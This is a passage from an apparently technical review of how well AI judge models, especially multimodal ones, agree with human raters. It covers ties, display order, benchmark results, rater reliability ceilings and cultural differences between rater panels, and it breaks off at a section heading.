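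Only part of the drop on MT-Bench is a correction for guessing. When people use two labels equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 85% agreement gives 0.70, a drop of just 15 points. Balance between labels lowers chance agreement, which is only a third when people use three labels equally often. Norman and colleagues wrongly say that balance raises chance agreement, and they attribute the larger drop on MT-Bench to its balance between wins for each side and ties.

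Ties are a likelier cause, because the raw agreement rates leave out the pairs that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. Suppose people call 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers, and a judge never calls a tie but matches people on 85% of the other pairs. Over all pairs, the judge agrees with people 68% of the time, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. The drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.47 is 38 points, close to the average of 38.6 that Norman and colleagues found, and ties account for 23 of the 38 points. So the low kappas on MT-Bench are weak evidence that the judges were guessing when people had a clear preference.

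The choice of measure can also change which judge looks better. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth of the 21 judges by raw agreement but only 13th by kappa. The choice of benchmark matters even more. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

### Ties

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of images, prefer one image in 80 pairs and call the other 20 ties. In the 80 pairs with a preference, a judge chooses the right image 50 times, chooses the wrong one 14 times and calls 16 ties. It also calls a tie in 6 of the 20 pairs that people tied. Its accuracy depends on the rule:

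| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep all pairs and give credit for matching ties | 56% |
| Drop people's ties and count the judge's ties as errors | 62.5% |
| Drop people's ties and make the judge choose, assuming it then guesses | 72.5% |
| Drop every pair that either side tied | 78% |

Papers differ in how they score a judge's ties. Li and colleagues counted them as errors in *GenArena*. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports accuracy on pairs where the judge's two scores differ, and gives the results with ties in an appendix. Chen, Dong and colleagues keep the ties and give the judge credit only when its verdict exactly matches the human one.

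The rule for counting ties matters most for judges that score images separately, because they often give two images the same score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-VL 8B at 59.4% on a public set of image pairs when the model compares the images directly. When it scores them separately, the paper lists 26.5%, with 58.0% in brackets. The bracketed figure probably leaves out ties. If so, the model gave both images the same score in more than half of the pairs, and ties account for almost all of the difference between the two formats.

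In *Ties Matter*, Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag show that rank correlations have the same problem. In one set of expert scores for English–German translations, 53% of pairs of translations of the same text tied, mostly because neither contained an error. The usual versions of Kendall's tau give a metric no credit for giving such pairs equal scores.

Their example has six translations, which people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it invents a difference in all six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. Three versions of tau that the WMT translation competition has used even give the second metric a perfect 1.0. Deutsch and colleagues recommend plain accuracy with credit for correct ties:

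$$\text{acc} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

This gives 93% for the metric with one mistake and 60% for the other.

A metric with decimal scores almost never produces a tie, so this measure would penalise it unfairly. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step they call tie calibration, which counts two translations as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy. The same step would suit an image judge that scores from 0 to 100, if researchers choose the threshold on one set of labels and test it on another.

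Ties can also inflate an average correlation. If a judge gives every image for a prompt the same score, tau-b for that prompt is zero divided by zero, and researchers usually leave the prompt out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a strong metric's scores into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose by a large margin. The rounding had mostly removed the texts whose translations were hardest to tell apart, without improving the metric's judgments. The same could happen with a multimodal judge that scores images from 1 to 5, so its average correlation means little unless the number of prompts included is also reported.

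### Display order

Researchers who show each pair in both orders, as Li and colleagues did, have to decide how to score conflicting verdicts. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and changes its choice on the remaining 30%. If every verdict counts separately, its accuracy is 75%. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, its accuracy is 60%. If researchers drop the conflicting pairs, its accuracy is 86%.

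If each pair is shown in only one order, the judge's measured accuracy can fall anywhere between 60% and 90%. If the judge picks the first image whenever its choice depends on the order, it will look right on 90% of pairs when the better image always comes first, and on 60% when the better image always comes second.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that nearly always repeated their verdicts but strongly preferred one position. For Qwen, one position's share of wins was 19 points from an even split. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is from the same family as Flash, the difference was only 0.2 points.

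### How well multimodal judges do

The first broad test of multimodal judges on single pairs was *Multimodal RewardBench*, by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025). It has 5,211 pairs of text answers to questions about images, on subjects from general knowledge to safety. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right answer in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most judges did worst on reasoning and safety.

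*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *Multimodal RewardBench*, also covers generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
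| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

Because every pair appears in both orders, the labels are balanced and kappa is about twice the accuracy, minus one. Averaged over the four tasks, this gives a kappa of 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.19 for GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks still use as their judge. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, was therefore wrong on about one pair in four. By August 2026, small trained judges had caught up on some tasks. Two 9-billion-parameter versions of *RubricRM* reached 72.0% for text to image and 75.4% for editing. The newest general-purpose models may do better.

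Asking a judge the same question several times hardly improves its accuracy. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine answers from the same judge, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for Qwen3-VL. The judges must therefore make most of their mistakes repeatedly.

They also checked whether these scores predict how useful a judge is for choosing among outputs. Seven judges each picked the best of eight responses in a knockout tournament. When GPT-5 chose, the image generator FLUX's score on a separate benchmark rose from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on hard visual questions rose from 32% to 45%. Across judges, accuracy on pairs correlated with the quality of the chosen responses at above 0.8 for every task and model. With seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.97, but the similar results across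 all the tests are reassuring.

#### Several criteria at once

A judge can choose the better answer overall without being able to explain why it is better. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of answers about images on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from invented details. The researchers mostly kept pairs in which the criteria conflict, for example because one answer is more complete and the other more accurate. They then asked 25 models for a separate verdict on each criterion.

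On open-ended questions, the best model, o4-mini, matched people on 69.7% of single criteria, but matched them on every criterion for only 32.8% of pairs. On reasoning problems, the figures were 80.9% and 53.2%. The lower figures are mostly the result of requiring a match on several criteria at once. Open-ended pairs have about 3.3 criteria each, so a judge that matched people on 69.7% of criteria, with independent errors, would match them on every criterion for about 30% of pairs. The same calculation gives 49% for reasoning problems.

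UnifiedReward, a model trained to judge images and text, matched people on 55% of the single criteria for open-ended questions. But when the criteria favored different answers, it chose the same answer on all the conflicting criteria in more than four fifths of the pairs. It seems to apply one overall judgment to every criterion. Five separate scores from such a judge give a developer little more information than one.

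#### Eight images for one prompt

Agreement between models and people can look much lower when they rank several images than when they choose between two. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected unusual image requests from social media, such as a photograph of a receipt with a given total. Five people each ranked the outputs of eight models for 200 of these requests. Three judge models scored the same outputs, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with the human consensus.

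| Judge | Kendall's tau-b | Equivalent share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.083 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.045 | 52% |

These correlations are far below the 0.557 that Hong and colleagues found for pixel art. The judges are older, but the method also lowers their correlations. They scored each image separately, and Ge and colleagues broke ties at random, so every tie became a guess. If a judge had tied half of the pairs, its tau on the pairs it separated would be about twice as high, but even 0.23 would be low. The judges' scores agreed much better with one another, with Pearson correlations of 0.48 to 0.63, so the majority vote used for the benchmark's main results may not be much better than a single judge.

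### Easy pairs and hard pairs

An agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs are tested. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* contains few easy pairs because Hu and colleagues first showed the candidates to nine judges and discarded every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. For the generation tasks, they then removed pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 74% to 80% therefore applies to pairs that are hard for models but clear to people. If 40% of the pairs in ordinary use were easy, and the judge got 98% of those and 76% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be about 85%. Ordinary use would also include pairs that people find ambiguous, which would lower the figure.

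Agreement also depends on whether the two images came from the same model. In text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro matched people 79.7% of the time when the images came from different models, but 70.4% when they came from the same one. For Qwen3-VL 32B the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%, so it matched people on images from different models about as often as Gemini 3 Pro did on images from the same model. Agreement on images from different models matters for a leaderboard, while agreement on images from the same model matters for picking the best of several pictures. Gemini 3 Pro's overall figure of 74.4% combines both kinds of pair, so it doesn't suit either use.

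Agreement varies just as much with the type of prompt. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports agreement ranging across judges from 54% to 83% for edits involving text in the image, but from 49% to 72% for a set of general edits. Including more text edits in a benchmark could raise every judge's score.

### Large errors and small ones

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose people rate images from 1 to 5, and a test has 50 pairs whose ratings differ by 0.2 points and 50 that differ by 2 points. One judge makes 25 mistakes, all on the close pairs, and another makes 25, all on the pairs that are far apart. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but a developer who always takes the judge's choice loses an average of 0.05 points per pair with the first judge and 0.5 with the second.

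Reporting this average loss next to the accuracy would show the difference, provided the human ratings are precise enough to measure the gaps. When only the judge's scores are available, the gap between them is still informative. To improve their judge, Kao and colleagues sort the pairs it gets wrong by how far apart its two scores were. They treat a wide gap as a sign that the judge's criteria leave out something important, and a narrow one as a missed detail.

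### Errors that lean one way

Some judges have a moderate overall agreement rate because they agree with people often on one kind of item and much less often on another. The reasoning task in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* includes pairs in which one answer is only text and the other also contains images, such as sketches made along the way. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.2% of these pairs when the better answer contained images, but on only 38.9% when the better answer was text alone. Gemini 3 Pro also favored answers with images, but with a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

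GPT-4.1 is the most extreme case among the stronger models. In the mixed pairs, it was right 82% to 93% of the time when people preferred the answer with images and 10% to 14% of the time when they preferred the one without. If both kinds of pair are equally common, its accuracy is about 50% and its kappa about 0, the same as for random guessing. Unlike random guessing, though, GPT-4.1 would move almost any system that draws sketches up a leaderboard, a bias that shows up when the results are split by which answer people preferred.

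### Do people and judges find the same items hard?

If people and model judges struggled with the same items, researchers could use disagreement among people to predict where a judge will fail. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 open-weight language models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

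The researchers used a Rasch model, a type of statistical model from educational testing. It separates the quality of a summary from the strictness of whoever rates it:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - t_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on quality $d$, and $t_c$ is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. The fitted model predicts every rating, and Cong and colleagues call an item hard if its actual ratings are far from the predicted ones on average. They fitted the model separately to the people's ratings and to the judges', which gave each item two hardness values.

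People and model judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a Spearman correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which items were hard, with a correlation of 0.09. When Cong and colleagues used only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty.

Some of this gap may be noise. A hardness value for people rests on at most eight ratings of one summary on one quality, and an unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything. The differences between the four qualities are harder to explain that way:

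| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

An item counts as hard here if its value is above the median for that group of raters. Model judges were less predictable than people when checking a summary against its source, and more predictable when rating how well its sentences fit together. Judges can agree closely on a wrong score, so being more predictable doesn't make them more accurate.

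All 17 judges were text models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for large multimodal judges. Still, it is a reason to be careful about using one group's disagreement to find the items that are difficult for the other. A developer who sends people only the images on which several judges disagree may miss the ones that all the judges get wrong. Cong and colleagues found that simple features, such as the length and wording of the article and summary, partly predict which items are easy for people but hard for judges, and a human check is likely to help most on those items.

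## How much people agree, and which people are asked

Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can do on single items. Suppose 70% of voters prefer one image in every pair and 30% prefer the other. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen voters agree only 58% of the time, because both side with the majority in 49% of cases and both go against it in 9%.

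### Noise in single votes

This noise also makes good and bad judges look alike. If a share $m$ of voters prefers the majority's image, and the judge picks that image with probability $a$, the judge agrees with a single vote with probability

$$ma + (1-m)(1-a).$$

With $m = 0.7$, a judge that picks the majority's choice 90% of the time agrees with 66% of votes, and one that picks it 80% of the time agrees with 62%. The second judge agrees with voters more often than voters agree with each other, even though 62% looks poor.

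Collecting more votes per pair raises the ceiling, but only for pairs where the population has a majority. The majority of three voters matches the majority of the whole population in 78% of these pairs, the majority of five in 84% and the majority of eleven in 92%. If half of the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half split evenly, the ceiling against single votes is again 70%, but extra votes don't raise it for the evenly split pairs.

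When both labels are equally common, a 70% ceiling on agreement caps Cohen's kappa at 0.40. The kappas of 0.05 to 0.30 that Han and Kim found on Arena's battles may therefore be less bad than they look, but we can't tell by how much because each battle has only one vote.

### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

For ratings on a scale, the equivalent of voters' agreement is rater reliability, the correlation to expect between two raters, or two panels of the same size, who judge the same items independently. The classical model treats each rating as a value that the whole population shares plus an error of the rater's own. If the shared values have variance $\sigma_T^2$ across items and the errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$, the reliability of a single rater is

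$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

Averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

Even a perfect judge, which gives every item its shared value, would have a correlation below 1 with the panel's average, because that average contains leftover error. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling as the square root of the panel's reliability, $\sqrt{R_k}$. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because reliability is the correlation between two panels that both contain errors, while a perfect judge has none.

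Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, provides a worked case. Five crowdworkers rated the coherence of news summaries, and the reliability of a single crowdworker was 0.49. The formulas give:

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

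A judge with a correlation of 0.75 against the five-person average has therefore reached 82% of what was possible.

The same model predicts that one crowdworker's ratings will correlate with the average of the other four at $\sqrt{R_1 R_4}$, or 0.63, and Narayanan measured 0.627. A perfect judge would reach 0.89 on that comparison, so matching a single human rater is a low standard when raters are noisy. This helps explain how three of the models in the study of faces could follow the average rating better than a typical person did.

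These calculations require raters' errors to be independent. If raters see each other's scores, or the same misleading thumbnail, the formula counts their common errors as shared values. The raters also have to come from one population, so that any of them could stand in for any other, and Spearman–Brown treats every item as equally hard to rate.

Cumlin's version drops the last assumption and allows a different number of ratings for each item. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with variance $s_i^2$, the ceiling is

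$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{mean of } s_i^2/m_i}{\text{variance of the items' average ratings}}}.$$

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. He tested the formula by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into two halves. For one collection of speech clips, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the halves, and the actual correlation was 0.801. The least accurate prediction was 0.258, when the actual correlation was 0.297.

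Ceilings can differ a lot between categories. Cumlin applied the formula to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech:

| Recordings | Model's correlation with people | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

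Noisy ratings explain part of the low correlation on bursty distortions, but the model also falls much further below its ceiling there than elsewhere. Without the ceilings, a developer couldn't separate the noise in the ratings from the model's own errors.

Rater noise matters much less for a leaderboard, because each system's score averages over many items as well as many raters. If a judge's leaderboard correlates poorly with a human one based on many votes, the cause is usually something other than rater noise.

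### Two human baselines

Papers often report how well people agree with each other as a baseline for the model judge. That baseline can vary a lot, as two recent figures, 48.4% and 0.91, show.

The 48.4% comes from *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train chatbots for users with different preferences. Thirteen people ranked four text responses by how well each suited a described user, and three language models did the same. Only 20 of the 96 cases had more than one human rater.

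| Comparison | Cases | Pairs in the same order | Same winner | Exact ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 20 | 48.4% | 33.0% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek with people | 96 | 53.7% | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen with people | 32 | 55.6% | 25.4% | 4.9% |
| GLM with people | 32 | 55.2% | 26.2% | 7.2% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 25% | 4.2% |

On pairs, people's measured agreement with each other is 48.4%, lower than the models' agreement with people, but that figure must be partly bad luck. If a share $m$ of a population prefers one item in a pair, two independent raters from that population agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which is never below 50%. With 20 cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 58%, the rate expected when voters split 70 to 30.

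The low agreement between models and people is therefore weak evidence about the models. They might be close to the ceiling or far below it, and Ding and colleagues caution that a judge isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a rater. Other results are clearer evidence against the judges. When the researchers reversed the order of the responses, DeepSeek chose a different winner in 42 of the 96 cases, although some of those changes may be random variation. DeepSeek also gave its best average ranking to the training method that people ranked last.

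The 0.91 comes from *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). DALL-E 3 made ten images for each of 75 prompts, such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit", and participants selected the images that matched. Five multimodal models rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation between a model's ratings and the share of participants who selected each image ranged from 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.56 for Qwen2-VL 72B.

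The human figure of 0.91 is a correlation between the averages of two groups, not between two people. Fu and colleagues split the 30 participants they kept into random halves of 15, correlated the halves' averages and repeated this 100 times. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.40 for one person, so a typical participant would correlate with the average of the others at about 0.62. The best model's 0.56 is only a little lower, but all five models are far below the ceiling of about 0.98 for correlation with the full panel's average.

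The models were much worse than a panel and perhaps slightly worse than one participant. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably replace human assessment. That is right if the aim is to reproduce the panel's average. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do much better.

In the image study, low agreement between models and people is evidence of real model errors, because the panel's average is so reliable. In the chatbot study, the human rankings are too few and too inconsistent to be good evidence of model errors. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since people can see whether a tiger is chasing a rabbit but have to guess what a stranger would find helpful.

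### Splitting items by how much people agree

A judge can match the human baseline overall and still be worse than people on the items with clear answers. Aparna Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Beyond Correlation*, which is a different paper from the speech-quality study with the same main title. One of their datasets has about 10,000 pairs of sentences, and for each pair, five people decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled the same pairs, 20 times each. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alphas:

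| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge's majority with people's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

If we look only at the first row, the judge seems slightly better than a person. This is because it does well on the items people disagree about, where the human figure is low.

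The comparison is uneven because the human column compares individuals, while the judge column compares two majorities, which are less noisy. In simulations, Elangovan and colleagues found that even random labels could appear to agree with people better than people agreed with each other when enough items were uncertain. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement on that item is 0%, but a coin flip always agrees with one of them.

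The human agreement of 1.00 on unanimous items is guaranteed, because the researchers selected items on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would sometimes dissent, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 overstates how far the judge falls short of a new human rater. A simpler and more useful figure is that the judge contradicted the five people on 11% of these items. Asking it again would rarely have helped, because its answers were almost the same in every run, with an alpha of 0.97 between runs.

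For a multimodal judge, the same split would separate mistakes on images that everyone agrees about from disagreements over images that divide people. This split requires several independent labels per image, which most preference datasets don't have.

### Items with more than one acceptable answer

A rater would sometimes accept two different answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, where the rater picks one option, from response-set rating, where the rater ticks every option that could reasonably apply.

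Suppose raters decide whether a picture is suitable for children. For one picture, 30% think only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think only "no" is, and 50% would accept either. If they must pick one answer, and 90% of those who would accept either choose "no", the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no", so the official label is "no". A judge that holds the same views in the same proportions as the raters, but says "yes" when both answers are reasonable, will answer "yes" 80% of the time and be marked wrong when it does. A judge that calls every picture unsuitable will be marked right on this one.

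Guerdan and colleagues write the general relation as

$$O_i = F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i).$$

$\theta_i$ gives the shares of raters who would accept each set of answers to item $i$ on careful reflection. $E_i$ describes their slips, $F_i$ describes how they choose when they accept more than one answer, and $O_i$ is the resulting distribution of forced choices. In the example, 30% of raters accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no" and 50% accept both. There are no slips, and nine tenths of the raters who accept both choose "no". Many other combinations of $\theta_i$ and $F_i$ produce the same 35 to 65 split, so we can't tell from forced choices alone how many raters would accept both answers.

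This affects which judge a developer chooses. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments, and measured how well each did the job it would be used for, such as deciding which comments to block. The judge selected by common validation methods performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several acceptable answers. The evidence is from text, but questions such as whether an edit looks natural leave at least as much room for two reasonable answers. Letting raters select both answers is an easy way to find out how often that happens.

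### Two panels, one judge

Everything so far assumes that raters come from one population with one set of shared values. Narayanan shows what can happen when they don't. The data are 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B, a text model, rate them too and compared it with each panel separately. Averaged over the four qualities:

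| Pearson's r | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One panel member with the rest of the same panel | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The crowdworkers agree with each other far too well for random clicking to explain why the judge's correlation with them is only 0.04. The experts' average also correlates with the crowd's at only about 0.04, so the judge predicts the crowd about as well as the experts do. A better judge might not help. From the smallest to the largest of six Qwen models, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

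On coherence, the panels' reliabilities are 0.79 and 0.83, so both pass a ceiling calculation. The crowd's ceiling is the 0.91 of the worked case, and dividing the judge's 0.03 on coherence by 0.91 still gives 0.03. Reliability measures whether raters agree with each other, and the crowd's raters agreed about something that has little to do with which system is better. The choice of system explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce, so a leaderboard of summarisers built from the crowd's ratings would be close to a random order. The choice of article explains 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance, more than the 6% expected by chance.

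These results probably also explain why people and judges agreed much better in the study by Cong and colleagues once the researchers kept only the experts and the largest judges. The study appears to have used the same summaries and the same eight people, so leaving out the crowdworkers may have mattered more than leaving out the small models.

Narayanan can't tell why the panels differ, and warns against concluding that crowdworkers are bad raters. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Their errors may therefore not be independent, as the analysis assumes, and their reliability is probably overstated. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to validate judges and found only this one suitable for the full comparison on single items.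 Two of the others have separate panels but contain responses from only one system, and most of the rest don't identify panels. Most developers therefore can't detect the problem in their own data.

### American and Chinese raters

The same kind of split occurs with images. For *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) generated 626 pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half with American subjects and half with matching Chinese ones. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each picture on a five-point scale. Agreement was high within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was -0.12.

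Both groups of raters understood what the pictures showed, since they placed them almost identically on a scale from Chinese to American. They disagreed about how good the contents were. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans and fresh prepared meals to many people in China. American raters scored the American pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones on average, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher.

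Lee and colleagues chose many of the items to divide Americans and Chinese people, so the -0.12 doesn't estimate how much the two groups disagree about pictures in general. Even so, both groups gave high scores to 227 of the pictures and low scores to 39. In a check on 30 pairs of real photographs, the groups disagreed in the same way, but less strongly.

Six multimodal judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, then rated the pictures. Their average distance from each group's scores was:

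| Pictures | From American raters | From Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 points | 1.10 points |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 points | 0.94 points |

All six judges, including the American ones, were closer to the Chinese raters than to the American raters on Chinese subjects. Much of this was due to the judges' scoring range rather than culture. They rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to pictures that the Americans scored that low, so their scores were closer to those of whichever group scored higher. On pictures that Chinese raters disliked and Americans enjoyed, the judges would be closer to the Americans for the same reason.

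Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural lean remains after allowing for the judges' avoidance of low scores. When they told the judges to answer as an American, five of the six still scored the Chinese pictures closer to the Chinese average. But the judges also still avoided low scores, so the experiment doesn't fully separate that tendency from a cultural lean. Adding five example ratings from either group made the judges fit the American raters slightly worse.

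The paper recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. A pooled figure can overstate that agreement. If two groups' average ratings are equally spread out and correlate at $r$, a judge that perfectly predicts the pooled average correlates with each group's average at $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$. For $r = -0.12$, that is only 0.66, even though the judge's correlation with the pooled average is 1.

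### Street scenes in Montreal

Urban planners have a practical reason to care whose impressions a model reproduces. For *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), twelve people from seven Montreal community organisations described 100 street scenes, half photographs and half realistic synthetic images, on 30 dimensions ranging from vegetation and seating to overall impression. Seven multimodal models completed the same task.

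The models did better on the dimensions where people agreed more, and most did better on visible features than on impressions. The exceptions help identify real model errors. For instance, people agreed well about which economic activities a scene showed, but the models scored only moderately there, so noisy labels probably don't explain the errors. The best model, Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.31 out of 1 over all dimensions.

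That 0.31 is hard to interpret because so few people rated each image. The participants completed 230 forms for 100 images, with between one and three per image. If an image had only one form, its "consensus" was one person's opinion. Where raters could tick several labels, a label was included in the consensus if at least half of them chose it, so with two raters, anything either person ticked was included. The data are also too sparse to compare the seven organisations or to tell whether, say, a wheelchair user and a cyclist would rank the streets differently.

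For overall impression, people mostly chose "accessible" and "comfortable", while several models often answered "not applicable". A follow-up paper, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), reports that the models were prompted to answer "not applicable" when uncertain, whereas people had a separate "cannot judge" option. Some of the apparent difference in perception therefore comes from the instructions.

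The follow-up proposes that benchmarks of this kind report human reliability next to the model's score on every dimension, along with the number of raters, the treatment of ties and how often people and models declined to answer. It also proposes giving affected communities a say in the categories and publishing each revision as a new version. By Mushkani's test, the reporting rule has little value if publishing reliability never changes which model looks better or how people use the results.

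### Does a leaderboard need more than one human ranking?

A single pooled human ranking may still be the natural target for a leaderboard, which has to put systems in some order. Disagreement about single images may not matter there. If American and Chinese voters disagree about individual pictures of dumplings but both think that generator A draws them better than generator B, pooling their votes preserves that order. *Jury Duty* can't show whether the two groups would rank generators the same way, because a single generator made all of its pictures.

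The reply fails when groups prefer different systems. Suppose one group prefers A in 60% of comparisons and another prefers B in 70%. A leads the pooled ranking only if the first group casts more than two thirds of the votes, so the order depends on who happened to visit the website. Collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change the result.

There is some evidence that this happens outside invented examples. According to Narayanan, Markus Freitag and colleagues found in a 2021 study that professional translators and crowdworkers, using different rating methods, ranked translation systems substantially differently. But those groups differed in expertise and method, and evidence that cultural groups rank image generators differently is still missing.

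Mushkani responds to the demand for one standard by arguing that benchmarks can keep a common test procedure while recording whose judgments define the target, and can treat a different set of categories as a different task. This seems workable for leaderboards too. A site can publish a pooled ranking, labeled as its visitors' ranking, and add separate rankings for any groups with enough votes. If the orders match, the pooled ranking is safe to use for all of those groups. If they don't, a company choosing an image generator for restaurant menus in Shanghai needs the Chinese voters' ranking and a model judge checked against Chinese voters.

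## When a model may replace human raters

The usual case for replacing human raters starts from a high correlation between a judge's ranking and a human one. That correlation justifies replacement only if four claims are true:

1. The judge ranks the systems in the test as people do.
2. It will also rank new systems, on new items, as people would.
3. The people in the test are the ones whose ranking matters.
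4. The user needs only the order of the systems.

### Where the argument can fail

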